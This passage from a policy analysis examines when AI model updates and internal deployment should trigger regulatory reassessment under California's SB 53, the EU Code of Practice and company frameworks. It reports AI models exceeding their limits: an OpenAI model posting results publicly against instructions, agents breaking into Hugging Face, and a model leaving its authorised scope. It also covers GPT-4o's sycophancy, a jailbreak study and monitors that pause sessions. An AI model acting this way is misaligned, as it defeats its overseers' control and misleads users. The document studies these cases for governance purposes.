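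The case is harder if a developer launches only the more restricted product, publishes its report, and removes half of the filters six months later, much as OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's cyber safeguards for some users. If only changes to the weights count as modifications, the developer has not modified the model.

Counting every change to a safeguard as a substantial modification would be too strict, since developers adjust filters constantly and often need to tighten them quickly. A rule could count only changes that loosen safeguards, but somebody would still have to judge which of those matter, since a filter also becomes looser when it stops refusing harmless questions about medicine. A list of the changes that count would make this easier. For instance, it might include removing or weakening any safeguard that the developer relied on in its last report to show that a catastrophic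 risk was acceptable.

### Small updates that add up

A developer can also change a model substantially through a series of small updates. Suppose that under a company's framework, a modification is substantial if it raises the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by 10 percentage points. The company updates the model every seven weeks, and each update raises the score by 3 points. After seven updates, or about a year, the score has risen by 21 points, though no single update raised it by 10.

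If the company compares each update with the version before it, the change is always 3 points and no report is ever due. If it compares each update with the version described in its last report, the fourth update brings the total to 12 points and triggers a new report after 28 weeks. SB 53 doesn't specify which baseline to use, and an "existing frontier model" could be either the version customers used yesterday or the one the developer last reported on.

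This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A gain of 3 points may be within the test's margin of error, so the engineers could find no measurable change seven times in a row. A customer who compared only consecutive versions of GPT-4o might also have missed how much the model had changed over its six listed updates.

SB 53's running total of training compute only determines which models count as frontier models, and the law has no similar rule for modifications.

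Some company frameworks come closer to accounting for gradual change. OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and one of its criteria is whether a model's capabilities have materially changed "since the last update". In context, this means the last update of the report, so small improvements since then are counted together. xAI plans a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, which would also detect gradual change, though possibly up to a year late.

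Under OpenAI's check, however, the company will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. In the autumn of 2026, the longest gap between its named GPT-6 releases was 27 days. If that pace continues and the new models keep improving, this exception could apply nearly every time. That is reasonable if the new model replaces the old one and gets its own report, but less so if customers keep using the old model, whose report may by then describe a version that is no longer available.

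SB 53 already requires large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The legislature could extend this requirement to models that customers use. More simply, it could specify that "substantially modified" means modified since the last published report.

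## Reassessing risk at every material change

A report on a model can go out of date without any release. The developer may give the model new tools or more computing time per answer, or an outsider may find capabilities that the developer's testers missed. Some regulators have concluded that no single release date matters much, and that a developer should keep assessing a model's risks and repeat the full assessment after anything that could change the result, whether or not the company calls it a launch.

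The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed attempt to require providers to reassess risk when a model changes materially. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. CSET reported that Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

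### Light tests and full assessments

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. They can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use a web browser).

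METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, shows when a company might choose to test its models. Its hypothetical developer tests a model each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or making it available to new teams. METR left the justification blank and did not present the template as a recommendation.

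If a light test gives a worrying result, the company may need to do a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Signatories must do a full assessment before placing a model on the market and again whenever their report on the model needs updating, but they can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

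The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations. Those four weeks are slightly longer than any gap between OpenAI's named GPT-6 releases in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI could keep up that pace by reusing results and by testing one model before it had released the previous one. But a developer that had to start afresh for each update would have to wait at least about a month between updates, although the EU never legislated a minimum interval.

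### Grounds for updating a report

Before launch, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its conclusion depends on the model failing most of a set of hacking tasks. This requirement is sensible because the company has to commit itself before it has a particular update to defend.

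Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the report if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
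- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred that involved this model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second example covers changes that a test based on training compute misses, such as letting a model make many attempts at each problem. The last two examples can apply when the developer has changed nothing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, another company with a similar model would have had good reason to check whether its own report was still accurate.

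The Code also covers products that share weights but have different safeguards, like Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Samwald and colleagues defined "model" to include versions with different tools or safeguards, and the report must describe the available versions and how their risks differ. A developer therefore can't avoid reassessment by arguing that it only removed a filter.

### Assessment first, release second

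Under the Code, a company normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report after it learns of the grounds for doing so. But if a deliberate change to a model makes a new report necessary, the company must complete the full assessment and the report before it makes the change available on the market. An accidental fault like those that affected Claude in August 2025 would fall under the looser deadline, and a new checkpoint would fall under the stricter one.

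This rule has an important advantage over a definition based on first supply because it applies whenever a company makes a change available. An A/B test on 1 per cent of European users would count, so a developer would have to finish assessing a materially riskier version before testing it on them.

The rule should also allow for repairs. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, it went back to a version it had already tested, and under the Code it could have relied on an earlier assessment that was still valid. A newly trained fix is harder to allow for because nobody has assessed it yet.

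The AI Office may receive the report on an update after customers receive the update itself. Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the office access to its first report by the time it places the model on the market, but it has five business days after confirming an update to share the revised report. The company can delay either report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If it does, it must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

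Suppose a company confirms an updated report and ships the new version on Monday 1 February 2027. The report is normally due by 8 February. If the 15 days are added to the usual five, which seems the natural reading, the full report can arrive on 1 March, four weeks after the update. The company must still have done the assessment, because only the delivery of the report is delayed. But an official who wanted to question that assessment might not get the evidence until after the company had withdrawn the update, as OpenAI did within days with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

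### The six-month update

Small updates can add up. The Code partly guards against this by requiring each signatory to provide an updated report, with a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

There are three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

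The first exception is narrow because it omits the word "materially". Almost any post-training changes a model's tendencies a little, so a company that keeps training its model could rarely claim the exception honestly. The exception for an imminent release is much broader. It matches the one in OpenAI's framework and has the same weakness when launches are frequent and customers keep using the old model. Legislators could fix this by allowing the exception only when the company is about to withdraw the old model.

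### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The remaining exception exists because a full set of duties would be wasteful for a small model that is weaker in every relevant way than one the company has already assessed. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially. The Code allows a negligible margin of error in the scores and lets the company disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

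If a model qualifies, the company is exempt from the six-month update. It also does not have to arrange independent external evaluations, give outside evaluators free access after launch, or publish a summary of its report. It must still assess the model before launch and update the report if its justification fails.

A reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. But a model placed on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also be a reference model, even without an assessment under the Code, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full duties.

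In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer can apparently use the previous version of a product as the reference for the next one if that version meets the conditions. The Code does not clearly prevent a chain in which each version is slightly more capable than its reference and then becomes the reference for its successor. SB 53 has the same problem of small updates adding up. A fixed reference, such as the last version that independent evaluators tested, would prevent it.

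### Who decides that the risk has changed

The provider makes most of these judgements itself. It chooses the trigger points, runs the tests, writes the justification and decides whether later events have undermined it. It also decides how much risk is acceptable. However, CSET pointed out that the provider must set its risk levels in advance and so can't easily adjust them to suit a particular launch.

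This arrangement makes a vague justification safer for the company than a precise one. If a report relies on the model scoring below 20 per cent on a biology test, a score of 30 per cent undermines it, but it is hard to say what would undermine a report that relies on the company's extensive safeguards. The AI Office should insist on measurable conditions when it reads the first report, because weak conditions will make every later decision harder to challenge.

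Still, the provider has less freedom than under SB 53. The standard is whether it had reasonable grounds, so an official can disagree with a company that ignored obvious evidence. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Those decisions would presumably include any decision that an update did not need a new report.

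The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this because it limits outside scrutiny. Watchdogs may be unable to compare a developer's framework with its report, as the Midas Project did in California.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to request information, access models and order recalls, as well as impose fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It does not appear to have announced any action over a missed or late reassessment. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, since the powers are new and a request for information need not become public.

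### Would a change of personality count?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came before the Code, but it is a good test case for what "materially undermined" covers. The Code covers more than capability. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent and a tendency to manipulate or deceive, and it treats a large number of users as a possible source of risk. It also lists public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks. A model that praises bad decisions to everyone who uses ChatGPT is therefore at least a candidate for reassessment.

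A Model Report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from an AI governance research centre, suggests checking whether the specification includes all the intended principles that could significantly affect systemic risk. OpenAI's published specification already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. A regulator could therefore have argued that the update departed from OpenAI's documented intentions, without having to decide how friendly a chatbot should be.

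There are good arguments on the other side. Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, depends on advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also flatter people. The closest risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess is "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Nobody had aimed GPT-4o's flattery at anyone. And if OpenAI's justification did not rely on the model being frank with users, a loss of frankness would not have undermined it.

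OpenAI also launched the update without recognising the sycophancy, so it could plausibly have argued that it had no reasonable grounds to redo its assessment. That argument would have been much weaker by the end of the first weekend, but by then OpenAI was already repairing the model. The Code would probably have required some light tests after post-training, but not necessarily any that measured sycophancy.

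OpenAI's own policy was even less likely to catch the problem. On 15 April 2025, nine days before the rollout began, the company issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which focuses on three areas of dangerous capability. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

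### Reassessment in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with numerical triggers for testing, and later moved towards triggers that depend more on judgement.

| Company | First published trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable model |
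| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: each new frontier model, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: first external deployment, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

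The old triggers were easier to check, at least for anyone with access to the training records, but they were crude and became cruder as developers found ways to improve models with little extra compute. The time limits for fine-tuning were an early attempt to deal with this. Companies can revise even these fixed limits, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it changed its own from three months to six.

Anthropic's later approach relies mostly on scheduled reports. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports explain why the company decided to continue developing and deploying its models. Anthropic commits to independent third-party review only if a model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the report. GovAI considers "highly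 capable" a very high bar. A regular report can cover many small updates at once, but it may arrive months after the update that changed the risk.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly look for gains in capability, so a change that made a model more flattering or less honest would not clearly require either to reassess risk. The Code is broader because it also names propensities.

OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, takes its "materially undermined" test from the Code but is looser in two respects. Every six months it checks for material changes in capability, while the Code's exception requires that capabilities have not changed at all. It also commits OpenAI to updating reports "as appropriate", while the Code requires the update before a deliberate change reaches the market. OpenAI has signed the Code and would have to meet its stricter wording to rely on it as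 evidence of compliance.

These comparisons may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### The objection to periodic reports

Microsoft made the clearest objection to reports at fixed intervals. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper without a named author, opposed six-monthly reports on whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The paper called these reports "not risk-based" and warned that they would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies instead update their reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists,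 shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft's objection was reasonable, because if neither a model nor its uses have changed, a second report six months later will mostly repeat the first, and few people are qualified to write either. Microsoft made a related complaint in April 2025 in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. That draft would have required companies to assess each model's risks four weeks after first notifying the Commission of it, usually before training had finished. Microsoft argued that these assessments would be premature and misleading.

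The final Code met several of these objections. It has no separate assessment four weeks after notification, and companies review their frameworks every 12 months unless something prompts an earlier review. The six-month rule remains for reports on the most capable models, except those that haven't changed, so it already depends partly on risk.

The best reply to Microsoft is that a company can't know the risk has shifted until it assesses it. A duty that applies only after a major shift depends on the company noticing one, and the company may miss several small changes or a new technique that makes an old model more dangerous. It also has a commercial reason not to notice. A regulator can check whether a report arrived by a set date without first proving that the model has changed.

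Like Microsoft, twelve European digital associations complained about paperwork, calling the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. BSA (2025), a software industry group, welcomed the final text as more flexible, but Bitkom, a German digital association whose members include Microsoft, still wanted changes to testing duties it described as very extensive but vaguely worded.

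Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every company must assess, arguing that manipulation depends heavily on how a product uses the model. The drafters kept it. If they had removed it, the case for reassessing an update like GPT-4o's would have been even weaker.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators could reduce the paperwork and the provider's discretion by agreeing in advance which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, including those that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has had express statutory authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described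 in the plan without applying again.

FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing AI software have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, measure performance and introduce the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

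A hypothetical monitor warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse. Its maker might get approval to retrain the software on new hospital data to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 95 per cent of emergencies on a fixed set of cases. Under that approval, the maker could release a retrained version that detects 96 per cent, but not one that detects 93 per cent. A version that also recommended drug doses would need a new application, because nobody had approved that use.

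The Code has a similar provision, but without the approval. Under Measure 7.3, a Model Report must describe in general terms how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The AI Office could build on this by letting a developer propose a class of routine updates, the tests for each one, and the scores that would require a full assessment. If a monthly update passed, the developer could ship it without writing a new report, but it could no longer decide after seeing a bad score that the score was immaterial.

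Such a plan would work less well for a chatbot than for a patient monitor. The monitor has one intended use and few ways to fail, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a list of tests will always have gaps. OpenAI's April 2025 update could easily have qualified as routine, and it would have passed any plan that used OpenAI's tests at the time. FDA guidance also recommends that manufacturers plan how to tell users about an update and monitor the device in use. For a chatbot, that part of the plan may matter more than the tests, and it should include the conditions for withdrawing an update.

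## Starting the duties before release

Most of the duties described so far begin when someone outside the company gets a model or an update. By then the developer's own staff may have used it for months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A duty that starts at release comes too late if the model can do harm or speed up the development of its successor before then.

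### Why internal use might need its own trigger

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. Staff sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, designed to comply with any request, and may let it read and change private code or start training runs. Outside customers normally don't get this version or these permissions.

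Internal use also affects later models. If a developer uses its best model to build the next one, what the public gets and how soon depends partly on decisions that no outsider sees.

Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the FDA detailed trial protocols before they start testing a drug, long before they sell it. The comparison is imperfect, because drug trials expose identifiable patients to a substance, while much internal use of a model affects nobody outside the company. The argument is more persuasive if internal models have already affected outsiders, as OpenAI's did at least twice in 2026.

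### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access, and they found that the model sometimes got around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within. Once, told to post its results only on an internal channel, it also posted them on a public site. The post did no obvious harm, and other people working on the same public benchmark built on the results, but it shows that internal use can have effects outside the company.

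OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI published no counts, the set of replays was small, and the company graded its own results. Still, it had found the problem, stopped using the model and changed it without a release that could have triggered a duty.

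The same month, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. A rule triggered by release would not have covered the breach. Neither would a rule triggered by internal deployment, if that meant only operational use, because the agents were taking a test rather than doing work for the company. A duty that started during training could have covered it, though notifying a regulator would not by itself have made the test environment more secure.

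### The EU's two-week notification

The AI Act already has a trigger of that kind in its two-week notification rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks start when a model meets this condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the second trigger exists because developers allocate computing power for large training runs in advance.

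Suppose a developer begins training on 1 March with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days. If the developer plans to use 3×10²⁶ FLOP in total, training continues until about 10 May, and post-training and testing might take until August. The developer knew by 1 March at the latest that the model would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so its notification is due by 15 March, about five months before release.

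The notification comes early enough to be useful, but it contains little information. It must show that the model meets the condition, and the provider may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, if the Commission rejects that argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Article 52 does not require the provider to say who is using the model or for what.

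A developer also has to notify the Commission only once per model, because the Commission treats a model and its later versions as the same model. A developer that notifies the Commission in March does not have to notify it again when staff start using a much stronger checkpoint in June.

It is also unclear whether a developer must notify the Commission about a model it never intends to sell. Article 52 has no exception for such models, but the Commission's answers describe the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A company could train a model only for its own research and argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

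### Recital 97 and a developer's own use

Recital 97 is the main guide to whether the Act's other duties cover such a model, but two of its sentences are hard to reconcile. In the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, one sentence exempts a model that its own provider uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

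The word "always" could mean that the exemption for internal processes does not cover the most advanced models. The order of the sentences supports this reading, and without it the sentence on systemic risk would add very little. But the word "relevant" does not specify which obligations apply, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. Article 2 applies the Act to providers of general-purpose models when they place those models on the market. Most people would not describe giving a model to one's own engineers as placing it on the market.

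Pistillo gets around this difficulty by pointing out that the Act also covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". If a developer builds its model into a coding agent and gives the agent to its engineers in Paris, it has arguably put the agent into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the agent as placed on the market. A model needs tools and access to other software to do much useful work in a company, so most serious internal use would count.

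The argument is less certain when all the engineers are in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act may still apply if staff in the EU use the system's output, such as its research results.

A developer might reply that it uses the model only for research and is therefore exempt under Article 2(6), which covers models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo doubts that this covers a model used to build the company's next product, because recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately. He borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. On this view, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps to improve a commercial chatbot. The distinction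 is sensible, but chemicals law also limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance per year, and AI research has no equivalent measure.

Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market determines how much the AI Office learns about it. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories to the Code of Practice must send the office a detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office would mainly get the company's general safety framework. If Pistillo is right that many internal models count as placed on the market, their developers must send full reports too, but he calls the question open.

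### Confidential summaries in California

SB 53 handles internal use more directly, by requiring large developers to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from it every three months. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* explains that the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and that a developer can use another reasonable schedule if it gives that schedule to the office in writing. Because the deadlines follow the calendar, nobody has to decide which day internal use began.

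Developers submit these summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the public does not see them. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internal models, but amendments replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

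A summary contains much less than an assessment. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives neither the underlying test data nor a way to check what the company has written. The word "any" is also a weakness, since a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter could argue that it has nothing to summarise. The law limits this somewhat by requiring a large developer's binding framework to describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

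SB 53 also comes close to regulating the start of internal use. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments as part of a decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the developer relies on the results, so a developer can choose whichever measure gives it the most time.

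A developer's incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. These reports would help the state learn how often internal models cause incidents, but only after the incidents have happened.

### What companies have promised

Pistillo lists the thresholds that several companies' frameworks set for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a system can accelerate AI research, including by making itself more capable. Google's 2025 framework has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but the company has since replaced that policy.

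These thresholds can apply before release because they depend on what a model can do. But a company has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold, so the framework must also specify when to test. If testing happens just before launch, the company may already have been using a capable model for research for months.

Companies also need to say what counts as internal. Meta's 2026 framework, also quoted by Pistillo, limits internal deployment to models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Under a strict reading, a model is no longer internally deployed once Meta shares it with one outside tester. If Meta gave that access mainly for evaluation, the model would not be deployed under SB 53 either. Some researchers avoid this gap by counting a model as internal even when a few outside experts can use it.

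### The case against an earlier trigger

The most important objection to counting internal use as release is that a rule meant to slow only products would then slow research too. Suppose a law requires 60 days between releases and a developer lets its staff try a new checkpoint on 1 March. The next checkpoint could not reach them until 30 April. Researchers who normally compare several checkpoints in a week would have to stop, whether they were working on the model's hacking skills or its safeguards. People who want to slow research should propose that openly rather than obtain it through the definition of release.

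There would also be far too many releases. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", according to the system card that Pistillo quotes. No single day stands out as the start of internal deployment. A company that gave staff a new checkpoint from each of five such projects every day would have 1,825 regulated events a year.

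Internal use is also hard to observe. Journalists and customers notice a product launch, but outsiders usually learn about an internal model only if the company discloses it or an employee leaks it. According to Kwon and Casper, this creates a circular problem for regulators, who need information to establish that a system falls under the law but can't demand that information until they have established this.

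Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but the regulator would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the request without breaching that prohibition. New York's RAISE Act improves on this by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, although the register identifies only the companies and doesn't list their internal models.

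OpenAI's July account supports this side too. Its tests had missed the problem, which staff found by using the model under supervision. If a law had banned internal use until OpenAI completed its usual tests, the model would presumably have passed them, and the same failures would have appeared later. OpenAI has an interest in concluding that gradual deployment works, but this part of its reasoning is sound.

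### When release stops and development continues

A developer can build and test a model without releasing it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company reportedly planned further training on the base model.

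Under a definition based on supply to outsiders, the shelved launch was not a release, so SB 53's launch report would not have come due and a minimum interval would not have started. That is the right result if the rule is meant to give hospitals and banks time to prepare, because they did not have to deal with a model that exceeded its authority, and OpenAI could use the extra training to fix it.

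If the purpose is to prevent developers from losing control of their models, stopping the launch leaves much of the problem unsolved. A model that exceeds its authority is at least as worrying on the company's own systems, where staff may give it more access than any customer would. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it came from the same base, customers received two rounds of changes at once, and a release rule would have covered none of the work in between.

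### Reporting internal use and waiting before it

Most objections to an earlier trigger are about making developers wait. A duty to report internal use takes staff time and raises concerns about trade secrets, but research can continue while staff write the report. Existing rules and commitments mostly require reports.

| Rule or commitment | What starts the duty | Report or wait? |
|---|---|---|
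| AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP condition, or the provider learns that it will | Report within two weeks |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | The calendar | Report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53, safety framework | A decision to use a model extensively inside the company | Review the risk assessments, with no fixed wait |
| RAISE Act, registration | A plan to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York | Register first, then renew every two years |
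| EU Code of Practice | Further development or use of a model with systemic risk | Wait if the risks are not acceptable |
| Anthropic's speed limit | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Wait 14 days before using it to develop the next one |

Kwon and Casper identify two main options for legislators who want better reports without regulating every checkpoint. Legislators could base the duty on what a model does, such as performing work that the company relies on or reaching sensitive infrastructure. This approach targets the risk well, but a regulator would depend on the company's description of the model's use. They could instead use a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power spent on running the model internally. A checkpoint that three researchers try for an afternoon would fall below any reasonable threshold, while one that writes much of the company's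 code for a month would probably exceed it. Computing power would be easier to verify, but the threshold would miss a dangerous model that the company uses only a little. For a duty to report, the mechanical threshold seems the better starting point, because an unnecessary report does little damage.

A duty to wait needs a much narrower trigger. The last two rows of the table show different ways to limit the duty. The Code makes the wait depend on risk, but the developer decides which risks are acceptable. Anthropic's rule sets a fixed wait and restricts only one use of the model, so staff can keep testing it during the wait. Any mandatory wait before internal use should also permit supervised testing.

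## Whether outsiders can detect an unannounced change

A regulator can enforce a rule about updates only if someone can tell that an update has happened. Users noticed the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because ChatGPT began praising terrible ideas, but most updates are less conspicuous. Researchers have since built statistical tests that detect very small changes for a few dollars a year. The tests work best on models available through an API. They rarely show what changed, and they are less reliable at detecting a version that only 1 per cent of users receive.

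### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In one task, they asked the models 500 questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number, and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning.

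The study showed a large change in GPT-4's behaviour, meaning what it does when given a particular prompt. It gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability, meaning something it can do, although many readers took the results as proof that the model had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* drew this distinction and pointed out that all 500 numbers in the study were prime. The essay also reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, which found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version was really checking for factors.

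The criticism is correct, but a regulator may care about behaviour too. Chen and colleagues also put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4 using a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of them in March and 31 per cent in June. A safety report written in March would have been out of date by June, even if the model's capabilities had not changed.

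The prime-number test also shows why accuracy is a poor way to detect updates. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50 per cent, even though nearly every answer had changed. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has changed should compare the two versions' answers to each question.

Chen and colleagues also had an easier job than a regulator would, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions and offered both at once. After a silent update, outsiders do not know there are two versions to compare.

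### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a general way to compare answers. An auditor wants to know whether an API is serving the same model as a reference, such as a copy of the original weights. The test has three steps:

1. Collect answers from both. In the main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and took an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source.
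2. Measure the distance between the two sets. The auditor takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. This gives an average match for pairs from the reference, for pairs from the API, and for mixed pairs. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
3. Work out how often chance would produce such a distance. The auditor pools all the answers, deals them at random into two new sets, and measures the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random deals that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5 per cent, the auditor concludes that the API and the reference differ.

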